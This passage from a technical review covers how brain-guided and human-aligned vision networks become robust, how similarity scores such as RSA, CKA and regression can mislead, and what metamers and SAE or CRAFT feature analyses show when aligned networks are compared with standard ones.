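The ranking of areas might be explained by the choice of layer to guide rather than by robustness in the brain. The second-to-last layer of a classifier has to separate categories, and higher visual areas group images by category more strongly than V1 does, so a target from TO suits that layer better. Comparing V1 guidance of an early layer with TO guidance of a late one would separate the effect of the brain area from that of the layer.

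### Low spatial frequencies as an explanation

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of a scene, and high frequencies carry fine texture and detail. Every image is a sum of patterns of different frequencies, so researchers can remove or replace one range and keep the others. Blurring, for example, removes high frequencies. Adversarial attacks on standard networks consist largely of high-frequency patterns, so a network that relies on low frequencies should be harder to fool.

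Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, tested whether reliance on low frequencies explains why training on neural data makes networks harder to fool. They used a ResNet18 trained to match similarities in mouse V1 and a VGG-19 trained jointly with macaque V1. The smallest change that fooled the network grew from an average of 1.34 to 3.09 with mouse data and from 1.93 to 2.64 with monkey data, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 255. Mouse data do not make a network human-aligned, but they show the effect most clearly. Both networks lost a little accuracy on clean images.

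One test used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different category. As the cut-off between the two rises, the first photograph contributes more of the hybrid, and at some point the network reports the two categories equally often. With images 32 pixels wide, which can hold at most 16 cycles, the standard ResNet reached that point at about 8.4 cycles and the mouse-trained one at about 5.9, so the mouse-trained network needed less of the low-frequency photograph to recognize it. As a share of the highest possible frequency, the point fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with mouse data but only from 0.43 to 0.38 with monkey data.

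The effect on the frequencies of successful attacks differs even more between the two species. Li and colleagues computed the frequency below which half of an attack's power lies, as a fraction of the number of pixels across the image. Training on mouse data lowered this frequency from 0.442 to 0.316. Training on monkey data lowered it from 0.316 to 0.306, a change smaller than the variation between images, although attacks on the monkey-trained network had to be 37% larger. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low in frequency.

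The animals' eyesight could account for the contrast. At the size each species saw the photographs, a typical V1 neuron prefers about 2.7 cycles per image in mice and 16.3 in macaques. A network trained on mouse recordings may become robust partly because mice see little fine detail.

Li and colleagues tested whether blurring alone makes a network robust by putting a fixed blur in front of an otherwise standard ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, this network was about as robust as networks designed for robustness. Stronger blurring eventually reduced accuracy on distorted images. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the robustness of other networks followed the pattern of the blurred ones less closely, so spatial frequency explains less of their robustness.

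The blur stays in place during an attack and weakens any fine-grained change before it reaches the network. The experiment therefore shows that discarding detail can make a network robust, but a network trained on recordings has no such filter and may have become robust in another way. Safarani and colleagues had already found signs of this when they filtered a noisy photograph to match the frequency content of the image reconstructed from their jointly trained network. If a preference for certain frequencies explained the reconstruction, the two pictures should have matched, but the filtered photograph had more background noise and weaker edges.

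### The frequency channel people use

Robustness might depend on one particular band of spatial frequencies rather than on low frequencies in general. Shao and colleagues summarize the evidence for such a band from *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). Noise within a channel one octave wide (the upper limit is twice the lower one) severely impairs people's recognition of objects, while noise outside it has little effect. Standard networks rely on a broader and more variable range of frequencies. In the images Shao and colleagues used, the human channel runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Blurring often leaves part of this channel intact, so some of the benefit credited to low frequencies could have come from the channel.

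Among the fMRI-guided networks and their controls, robustness rose with reliance on the human channel (rank correlation 0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87), and fell with reliance on the octave above the channel (−0.81). But the networks differ in which brain area guided them, so any property that changes steadily from V1 to TO will correlate with robustness.

Shao and colleagues therefore changed the frequencies directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of all frequencies outside a chosen band. Phase scrambling keeps the contrast at each frequency but shifts the light and dark patterns so they no longer form shapes. The network then has to rely on the intact band.

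Biasing networks toward the human channel made them less robust, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. A bias toward low frequencies improved robustness slightly or not at all, even though it increased the networks' reliance on those frequencies much more than fMRI guidance had. A bias toward both bands also lowered robustness. Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies.

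The harm from the human-channel bias is hard to interpret on its own, because that training also scrambled the low frequencies, which were more important in the last test. The low-frequency result is more informative, because if low frequencies were the main cause of the robustness gained from fMRI guidance, a larger shift toward them should have produced at least as much robustness.

The frequency-biased networks also gained little or no similarity to human V1, V4 or TO in how they arrange images. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is a by-product of learning a more human-like representation. They favour a geometric explanation, in which robust networks keep the images of each category close together and easy to separate from others. In earlier work that they cite, giving networks only the coarse geometry of human responses qualitatively reproduced the robustness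 gains. Mehta and Bonner similarly found that a few broad classes can make a network more brain-like, so it is unclear whether the coarse geometry has to come from a brain.

*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images lets networks recognize objects over a broader range of frequencies, so this training does not reproduce the narrow human channel either.

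### Shuffled recordings and substitute targets

Shuffling the recordings as a control preserves their statistics but destroys their relation to the images. It removed the benefit for Safarani and colleagues' V1 network and for the fMRI-guided networks. But Jain and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Federer and colleagues in which shuffled V1 data, or random data with similar statistics, helped about as much as the real recordings.

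The choice of loss may be part of the reason. Jain and colleagues aligned three stages of a small network with macaque V1, V4 and IT, using three losses in turn, and tested the results on 19 kinds of distortion:

| Loss | What it rewards | Distortions with a reliable gain | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCA | Correlation between transformed network and neural responses | 0 | Large drops on all 19 |
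| VICReg | Closeness of the two responses to an image, with varied and non-redundant features | 4 | Reliable differences on 9 |
| InfoNCE | A closer match to the neural response to the same image than to other responses | 1 | None |

The abstract lists two gains from InfoNCE, but the results section lists only one. DCCA did no better with correctly paired brain data than without any neural data. It appears to depend most on real brain data because shuffled recordings made the network worse. A drop under shuffling is therefore evidence of a benefit from brain data only if the network trained on correctly paired data also outperforms one trained without neural data.

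As a harder control than shuffling, Attias and colleagues replaced mouse V1 with a structured target that does not come from a brain. They noticed that the similarities in the mouse data correlate strongly with plain pixel similarities but are more pronounced. So they set the target to 1 for pairs of images whose pixel similarity exceeds a threshold, to −1 for pairs below the negative threshold, and to 0 for the rest. This target trains the network to represent nearly identical images identically, which is a reasonable defence against small changes.

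Networks trained on these pixel targets were about as robust to noise and to two kinds of attack as networks trained on the mouse data. Training on unprocessed pixel similarities had worked less consistently. The comparison slightly favours the pixel targets, because Attias and colleagues chose the threshold and the penalty's strength partly for robustness. Their attacks also had no access to the network's gradients, so they were weaker than some other attacks. Still, it seems that networks can gain similar robustness without data from mouse V1.

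The same may not hold for IT cortex or TO, whose similarities depend more on categories than on pixels. The networks guided by V1 are a partial control for TO, since V1 responses are also structured and come from the same people and images. Their gains were smaller, but a target built from category labels would be a better test.

More robust networks are also not always more similar to the brain. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that adversarially trained networks have frequency preferences closer to those of macaque V1 and predict its neurons better. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* studied the higher visual areas V4 and IT, comparing the category decisions decoded from networks and from monkeys' neurons image by image. It found that nine adversarially trained networks were less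 similar to standard networks but no more similar to the monkeys.

### Speech models tuned on fMRI

A speech model may predict a listener's brain activity because it represents what the words mean, or because it tracks simpler properties of the sound that also affect that activity. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned speech models on fMRI recordings. The tuned models better matched brain activity related to meaning, and that match depended less on low-level speech features. They also did better on several tasks that require different degrees of semantic understanding, and their late layers were more strongly biased toward meaning.

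This differs from the change that mouse recordings produced in a vision network, which came to favour other low-level features. The tuned speech models may still represent the sound of speech and use it for other purposes. To test whether the shift toward meaning causes the performance gains, researchers would have to remove the semantic information that tuning added to the late layers and check whether the gains disappear.

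## What similarity scores between representations show and miss

Most of the comparisons described so far produce a single score, such as neural predictivity in the surveys or centred kernel alignment (CKA) in the experiment that fine-tuned CORnet-S on IT recordings. Each score is unaffected by certain differences between representations, and we need to know which ones they are to interpret a comparison between an aligned and a standard network.

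### Distances, dot products and predictions

Suppose two systems respond to the same $n$ images. The matrix $X$ has one row per image and one column per unit of the first system, $Y$ does the same for the second, and every column has mean zero. The columns of $X$ cannot be paired with those of $Y$, because nobody knows which unit of a network, if any, matches a given neuron.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing distances between images. For each system, researchers compute the distance between every pair of images, and then correlate the two lists of distances:

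$$D^X_{ij}=\|x_i-x_j\|,\qquad \text{RSA}=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)$$

They often correlate ranks instead of the distances themselves, so that only the order of the distances counts.

CKA uses dot products between images in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that one can also write it in terms of units:

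$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ corresponds to a pair of units, one from each system, and is large when the two units vary together across images. Units that vary a lot therefore influence CKA much more than units that vary little.

This formula overestimates similarity when there are few images, because every image is highly similar to itself in any representation and these self-similarities raise the score. If two systems produced only random noise in 1,000 units each, their CKA over 100 images would be about 0.91. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe corrected versions, one of which leaves out the self-similarities, and warn that the choice of version can change the result considerably. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel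 Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the same bias in comparisons between networks and brains.

Neural predictivity comes from a regression. With $B$ for the fitted weights, the share of the neurons' variance that the network explains is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|Y-XB\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}$$

With enough units, such a fit can be perfect on the images used to find $B$, so the score must be computed on other images. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the procedure behind Brain-Score. The procedure averages each neuron's response between 70 and 170 milliseconds, then uses partial least squares (PLS) to predict that average from 25 weighted combinations of the network's units. The score for a visual area is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses across its neurons.

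Researchers express this score relative to a noise ceiling. As with the ClickMe maps, they estimate the ceiling from split halves, here of the repeated presentations of each image (*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, 2023). *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the ceiling as harder to estimate than it looks. An error in the ceiling shifts the scores of all networks on the same neurons together, so it matters less for comparing two networks than for judging how far either is from the brain.

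### What each score ignores

The strictest scores pair each unit of one system with a unit of the other and average the correlations within the pairs. They are useful for comparison because they depend on what individual units do:

| Change to a network's representation | RSA and linear CKA | Regression from network to neurons | One-to-one matching of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | No effect | No effect | No effect |
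| Multiplying all responses by one positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotating the representation | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |
| Stretching one direction | Changes the score | No effect if the fit is unrestricted | Usually changes the score |

The entries for CKA and regression follow Kornblith and colleagues, and *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same properties for RSA with ordinary distances. Brain-Score's regression is slightly restricted because it uses PLS with 25 combinations of units. According to *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023), PLS is the same as ordinary regression only if it uses all possible combinations. With only 25, a direction in which the network varies very little may not contribute, and stretching it could raise the score.

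To see what it means to ignore rotation, take a layer with one neuron that responds to dogs and one that responds to buses. A second network has the same layer rotated by about 53 degrees. If $a$ and $b$ are the responses of the first network's neurons, those of the second are $0.6a-0.8b$ and $0.8a+0.6b$:

| Photograph | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Bus | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
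| Dog and bus | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

All six responses differ between the two networks, and neither neuron in the second network is specific to dogs or to buses. But in both networks the dog and the bus are $\sqrt{50}$ apart, and the third photograph is at a distance of 5 from each, so RSA and CKA are both exactly 1. Regression also fits perfectly, because 0.6 times the response of the second network's first neuron plus 0.8 times that of its second equals the dog neuron's response.

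The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so that the two networks give the same answers. However, many networks set negative values to zero before the next layer. This leaves the first network's responses unchanged but turns the second network's into (3, 4), (0, 3) and (0, 7), so that the bus alone and the bus with a dog differ only in strength. Two networks can therefore have a perfect similarity score at one layer and different circuits after it.

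Scores can also be close to perfect when one network lacks a feature that the other has. Suppose a standard network encodes ten uncorrelated features of equal variance and a watermark feature, while its harmonized partner encodes only the ten. If the watermark feature varies as much as the others, CKA is $10/\sqrt{110}$, or 0.95. If it has a tenth of their variance, CKA is 0.9995. CKA would hardly change, even though the missing feature might explain the harmonized network's cleaner attribution maps. Regression in both directions is more informative. When all eleven features have equal variance, the standard network predicts the harmonized one perfectly, but the harmonized one explains only 91% of the variance in the standard one.

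Equal similarity to brain recordings is even weaker evidence that two networks have the same features. If the recorded neurons respond equally to shape and colour, a network that encodes only shape and one that encodes only colour could each explain half of the variance in the neurons' responses.

### Whether stretching should count

RSA and regression can give opposite results for the same pair of systems. In an example from Muttenthaler and colleagues, one system encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and another does the reverse. Regression scores the systems as identical because each contains both signals, but RSA scores them as very different because signal A determines most distances in one and signal B in the other.

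Regression and RSA disagree in the same way about networks produced by gLocal, which consist of an original network followed by one matrix. If the matrix is invertible, unrestricted regression gives the original and aligned networks the same neural predictivity, because the fitted weights can undo the matrix. But RSA reflects the new arrangement of images that the matrix was meant to produce. Researchers who used only regression could conclude that this kind of alignment had no effect on brain-likeness.

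Kornblith and colleagues argue that similarity scores should not ignore such stretching, even though a later layer can undo it by adjusting its weights, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. Gradient descent learns first from the directions with the most variance, so the scale of a direction affects what a network learns. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar high-variance directions, which suggests that scale reflects something about the task.

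They also prove that any score unaffected by invertible linear changes gives the same result for every representation with at least as many independent units as images. In their experiments, CKA correctly matched the layers of networks that had started from different random weights, while regression and related scores failed. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, point out that this comparison did not test the regressions on new images, so overfitting could explain their failure. They cite a later study by Han and colleagues in which regression tested on new images identified most, but not all, networks.

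For a matched pair of networks, the choice of similarity score depends on what one expects alignment to change. The similarity experiments suggest that it mainly changes how much weight a network gives to properties it already represents. If so, a score that ignores stretching will miss much of the effect.

### Recovering a known network from simulated choices

Caption-trained networks and a classifier trained on three billion images agreed with people almost equally well after a matrix was fitted to human similarity judgments. The networks may contain equally human-like information, or the matrix may hide their differences. The human data cannot show which is true, because nobody knows the representation behind people's choices. Avitan and Golan therefore simulated experiments in which a known network replaced the participants.

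The researchers fitted a full matrix to each of 20 vision networks, using about 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They then made each network's choices as variable as people's, so that even a perfect predictor would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

In each simulation, one of these fitted networks produced choices for a set of triplets. Avitan and Golan then took the original representations of all 20 networks, including the one that had produced the choices, and learned a new matrix for each from those choices. The method succeeded if the true network best predicted choices about images not used in the fitting. They ran 600 simulations for each dataset size, 30 per network.

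With a few thousand triplets for training, the network that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With about 100,000 triplets, a typical size for a smaller experiment, it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. This measure is strict, because a close second counts as a failure, but four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had produced themselves.

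Differences in the number of fitted weights do not explain the failures, because giving every network the same 500 input dimensions did not help. Identifying only the true network's type of training objective or architecture was not much easier. In a larger set of 30 networks, the winning network matched the true one's type of objective in only 73.7% of simulations with the most data, and its type of architecture in 70.3%, although there were only two types of architecture.

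The errors were also systematic. The comparison often picked a ResNet-50 version of CLIP when another network had produced the data. The hardest networks to recover were those whose geometry had changed most when Avitan and Golan fitted them to the human choices. This is probably because such a network has to relearn a large change from limited data, while a network that started closer to the human arrangement needs only a small one. Networks with many effective dimensions after fitting were also harder to recover.

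Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility in fitting: no fitting, one weight per unit, a matrix with ten output dimensions, and a full matrix. Each increase in flexibility improved predictions of the human choices. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and no single one was significantly better than the rest. In the simulations, more flexibility made it harder to tell which network had produced the data.

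These results concern one behavioural task, and Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be more or less severe for neural recordings. The simulations were also easier than a real experiment, because the true model was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate in a real experiment is the human visual system. The recovery rates also depend on the set of networks. An aligned network and its standard counterpart are probably more alike than most pairs of the 20 networks, so their differences may be even harder to detect after fitting a matrix.

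Researchers could run the same simulation with just the two networks of a matched pair before interpreting a difference in fitted scores. They could also choose images on which the two networks disagree. Avitan and Golan recommend this in general, and the AligNet experiment used such images to compare an aligned student with an unaligned one.

### Same features, different mixtures

Superposition can make two networks look dissimilar even though they have the same features. Suppose each of four images shows only an ear, a wheel, a watermark or grass, and two networks encode these four features in two neurons:

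| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Wheel | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Watermark | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Grass | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Network A puts the ear opposite the watermark, while network B puts it opposite the wheel. The best one-to-one matching of neurons has an average correlation of 0.5, CKA is 0.5, and regression explains half the variance. RSA is −0.5, because the image pairs furthest apart in one network are closer together in the other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four entries, only one active per image, could recover the same four features from both networks, and every score computed on those features would be 1.

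Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, develop a theory of this effect for one-to-one matching. They write the two networks' responses as $X=ZA$ and $Y=ZB$, where $Z$ holds the features shared by both, and $A$ and $B$ describe how each network mixes them into its $N$ neurons. If the features are uncorrelated and all neurons have equal variance, the matching score is

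$$\frac1N\max_{\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(A^\top B\big)_{i,\Pi(i)}$$

where $\Pi$ is a way of pairing the neurons. The features themselves have dropped out, so the score depends only on how the networks mix them. If each neuron in one network encodes a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the correlation within the best pairs is $1/\sqrt n$. For three features, that is 0.58. The theory also gives conditions under which separating the features restores a score of 1. The features must be sparse enough, the mixtures must keep them distinguishable, and the method must recover them exactly.

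To test this, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they mixed the shared features differently. Replacing the neurons with SAE features raised the matching score considerably for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. It lowered the score for networks with 8, perhaps because they had stored few of the same features.

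They then compared pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers, again trained from different starting weights on ImageNet. SAE features raised the matching score in a deep layer of both architectures and in a middle layer of the transformer, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that this layer has simpler features with less superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits.

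With regression, only the predicting network needs an SAE, because the fitted weights can recombine the SAE's features to match the other network's neurons. Applying an SAE to the predicting network alone usually improved prediction. Applying SAEs to both networks mostly made it worse than using none, probably because the two SAEs' errors add up.

SAE features also improved predictions of human fMRI responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in one participant, with similar results in the other three. Part of this gain may be unrelated to superposition. Keeping only the strongest features is a nonlinear operation, so a linear readout of SAE features can predict things that a linear readout of the original neurons cannot. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might construct new representations instead of uncovering existing ones. SAE feature lists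 are also unstable, which makes these scores more uncertain.

Longon and colleagues speculate that more superposition in the most accurate networks could contribute to their poorer predictions of IT neurons. Repeating the surveys with SAE features would test this. If the decline in prediction disappeared, the most accurate networks would have features as brain-like as those of earlier ones, but mixed in a way that makes them harder to read out.

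Superposition probably affects the similarity scores of some matched pairs more than others. The aligned copy of DINOv2 started from the original's weights, so the two probably mix most of their features in the same way. The harmonized vision transformer and its standard partner were trained separately and may mix the same features differently. To find out how much of their dissimilarity is due to harmonization, researchers would need to know how dissimilar two separately trained standard transformers are.

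### Images that a network cannot tell apart

The scores above compare responses to photographs, in which many properties occur together. Furry things usually have animal shapes, for example, so a network that responds to fur texture and a neuron that responds to animal shape can give almost the same responses. To separate such properties, researchers can construct images that keep what the network responds to and let everything else vary.

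Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call these images model metamers. A metamer of a photograph produces nearly the same activations as the photograph at a chosen stage of a network. If $A$ denotes the activations for the photograph and $A'$ those for the new image, the procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to reduce

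$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

while the network's weights stay fixed. Feather and colleagues used 24,000 steps per image. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than those of randomly paired training images matched each other, and if the network assigned both to the same category. Once the activations match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, because the later stages receive no other information about the image.

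People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck. Metamers from the early stages of ten standard vision networks were easy to recognize, but recognition fell through the later stages and was close to chance by the last ones. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified them as reliably as the original photographs, so they were insensitive to changes that make an object unrecognizable to people.

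Self-supervised networks gave similar results, although metamers from the middle stages of some were easier to recognize. Training networks on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers easier to recognize.

Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognizable in every vision network tested, while training with random pixel changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs. The benefit does not seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness and recognizability were not significantly correlated (0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but metamers were much more recognizable from the version with filters that prevent distortion when the network shrinks its internal images than from the version with a simulated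 V1 stage.

The reason may be that adversarial attacks and metamers reveal opposite mismatches between networks and human perception, so fixing one need not fix the other. An attack changes the network's answer by altering an image in ways a person doesn't notice, while a metamer looks entirely different to a person but leaves the network's answer unchanged.

Brain-prediction scores did not reflect these differences. The first five networks Feather and colleagues tested included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a Brain-Score benchmark, yet their late-stage metamers were unrecognizable to people. Across 26 networks, Brain-Score results for V1, V2, V4 and IT did not correlate significantly with how well people recognized the metamers, after correction for multiple tests. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and 26 networks may be too few to detect a moderate relation. A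 very strong relation is unlikely, because both measures were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92 for IT. Feather and colleagues also found no significant relation for auditory networks with either regression or RSA.

Other networks also usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers. The insensitivity is therefore often specific to one network and not required for object recognition. Individual people might have insensitivities of their own, but nobody can test this without access to all of a person's neural responses. Changes to training and architecture did reduce the insensitivities specific to individual networks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have as many as standard networks do.

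Recognizable metamers are not sufficient evidence of human-like vision. A network that copied its input would pass the test perfectly, because its metamers would be identical to the photographs. The test is more useful for ruling networks out and for finding the stage at which they diverge from people.

None of the networks in these experiments had been trained on human importance maps or similarity judgments. Generating metamers from both networks in a matched pair could show whether alignment removes insensitivities that people do not share, and at which stage. Metamers would test the harmonizer especially well, because its loss concerns only tiny changes to photographs and a metamer can differ from its photograph in almost every pixel.

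### Choosing a score for a matched pair

Different questions about an aligned network and its standard partner call for different comparisons, and each needs a check of its own:

| Question | Comparison | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Has alignment rearranged the images? | RSA or corrected CKA between the two networks | The same score between two standard networks from separate runs |
| Has one network lost information that the other has? | Regression in both directions, tested on new images | The variance that each direction leaves unexplained |
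| Is the aligned network closer to people without any fitting? | Its own distances or choices against human ones | Images unlike those used for alignment |
| Does the aligned network contain more of the information in brain responses? | Neural predictivity | A simulation to test whether the method can tell the two networks apart |
| Do the networks mix the same features differently? | One-to-one matching before and after SAEs | Several SAEs for each network |
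| Does the aligned network ignore fewer things that people notice? | Recognition of metamers from each stage | How well the network still recognizes ordinary photographs |

Testing for a single feature, such as the watermark, requires a more specific method than a similarity score over a whole layer. Researchers could collect photographs with and without the watermark and train a simple classifier to predict its presence from each network's activations. If the classifier worked for the standard network but not for the harmonized one, that would suggest that harmonization had removed the information, or at least made it inaccessible to a simple classifier. If it worked for both, the harmonized network's later layers might or might not still use the information.

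## Comparing the features inside aligned and standard networks

Researchers would use a classifier to look for a watermark only if they already suspected that watermarks matter. To find differences nobody has thought of, they have to extract the features of each network and compare them. Very few have done this for an aligned and a standard network. The earliest direct comparison seems to be a short analysis in the 2023 paper in which Linsley and colleagues used harmonized networks to predict the activity of neurons in IT cortex.

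### Two ResNets taken apart with CRAFT

Linsley and colleagues used CRAFT, a method that addresses a weakness of attribution maps, which show where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, give the example of a ResNet50 that labels a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traces the mistake to two concepts, dirt and ski pants, which are both common in photographs of people shovelling.

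CRAFT cuts photographs into crops and records a layer's activations for each crop. These form a matrix $A$ with one row per crop and one column per unit. The method requires activations that are never negative, as in any layer that sets negative values to zero. It then looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, whose product comes close to $A$:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\big\|A-UW^\top\big\|_F^2$$

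Each column of $W$ is a concept, written as a pattern across the units, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose a layer has three units, a face produces the pattern (2, 0, 1) and grass produces (0, 2, 1). A crop with a whole face and half as much grass then has the activations (2, 1, 1.5). The factorization recovers the two patterns from many such sums. Because the entries of $U$ and $W$ can't be negative, concepts can only be added together. Without this rule, the method could describe a face as an average crop minus some grass, which might fit the activations equally well but would not isolate the face.

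CRAFT extracts far fewer concepts than the layer has units, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually extracts several times as many features as there are units. One CRAFT concept can therefore combine several features that an SAE would separate. To split an unclear concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer. It also estimates how much each concept affects the network's output, because a concept that makes sense to people may have no effect on it.

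Linsley and colleagues applied the factorization to the activity that a harmonized and a standard ResNet-50 predicted for IT neurons, then searched all the image patches for the best illustrations of each feature. For the harmonized network, parts of faces, arms and heads accounted for most of the variance. The most important features for the standard network were the background, oriented edges and a mixture of head, body, arm and hand parts. So the standard network also captured information about bodies, but in a less specific form and alongside features that seem irrelevant to these neurons.

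The evidence comes from 31 neurons in one monkey's face patch and only 14 photographs, and features of faces and heads were always likely to predict such neurons best. The analysis also covers only the parts of each network that a linear fit to these neurons uses, so it would miss a feature that matters greatly for naming objects but does not help predict the neurons. As in the original harmonizer study, the team used a standard network that it had not trained itself, so the two ResNets may differ in more than their use of human maps. The results plausibly explain why the harmonized network predicted these neurons better, but they do not show everything that harmonization changed.

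### Asking people to point at features

In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin and colleagues compared features on a much larger scale, and in a more closely matched pair of networks, to find out whether alignment makes features easier for people to understand. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that it does, treating better prediction of human similarity judgments as a sign of more understandable features.

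The researchers compared DINOv2, a copy of it aligned on the fine-grained NIGHTS judgments, and DINOv3 as a second standard network. They trained an SAE with 7,680 features for each network. They also trained a linear classifier on top of each network to find out which features mattered for its answers. For each network, they then used the same 559 photographs, one from each of 559 broader classes that cover the ImageNet categories, and selected the three most important features per photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per network.

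In each trial, a participant saw a synthetic image computed to activate a feature as strongly as possible, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing which parts activate it. The researchers made the heatmaps with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. The participant then clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. Of the 162 participants, 119 passed the checks on attention and understanding.

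| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with NIGHTS | Median score for clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84% | 86.8% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Aligned DINOv2 | 77% | 95.5% | 86.8% |

The aligned network's features were significantly easier to locate than those of either standard network, and the two standard networks did not differ significantly from each other. Colin and colleagues also report weak evidence that the differences between networks are concentrated among the most important features. They base this on an effect of importance rank on the scores, which shows only that scores depend on rank. Showing that the gap between networks also depends on rank would require an interaction between network and importance rank.

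Aligned features also looked different. They covered small, consistent parts of the photographs and seemed to depend less on the surrounding scene. The synthetic images that activated them most were visually poorer. Colin and colleagues suggest that the loss of context explains the lower ImageNet accuracy, but they judged both changes by looking at examples and did not measure them. They also acknowledge that the study covers only one family of networks, one kind of alignment and one definition of interpretability.

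### How the clicks become scores

Heatmaps differ in shape. Some features are active over half the photograph and others only on a small spot, so the raw heatmap value under a click would not be comparable between them. Colin and colleagues therefore rank the clicked pixel within its own heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

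$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile and the participant clicks on a pixel at the 94th, the click is 80% of the way from the mean to the maximum (0.24 / 0.30). The score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5.

The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would score below this on most heatmaps. If every pixel is equally likely to be clicked, the expected score is $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.40 in the example. In a more concentrated heatmap, a few high values pull the mean up to a higher percentile. With the mean at the 90th percentile, random clicks would average 0.30, and a click at the 94th percentile would score 0.70 instead of 0.90. The formula therefore penalizes local features more than diffuse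 ones, so it cannot explain why the aligned network scored higher.

Clicking habits could be a reason, because someone who has understood nothing may still click on an animal's face and would do well if the feature happens to be there. Colin and colleagues found a similar problem in an older test, in which participants choose which of two new images activates a unit more strongly. They replaced the informative examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because participants could still rule out one image by what the unit does not respond to. Relative to these baselines, the transformer's units were more interpretable, although the ResNet had the higher raw score. The same control would be useful for the click test. If people who had seen uninformative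 examples also scored higher on the aligned network, part of its advantage would come from where its features appear in the images rather than from how well people understand them.

### Six transformers

Colin and colleagues describe this control in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026). The paper also extends the clicking task to six vision transformers and adds a second task, in which participants described a feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the image regions that activate the feature. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

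| Network | Training | Median score for clicks | Match of description and images | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
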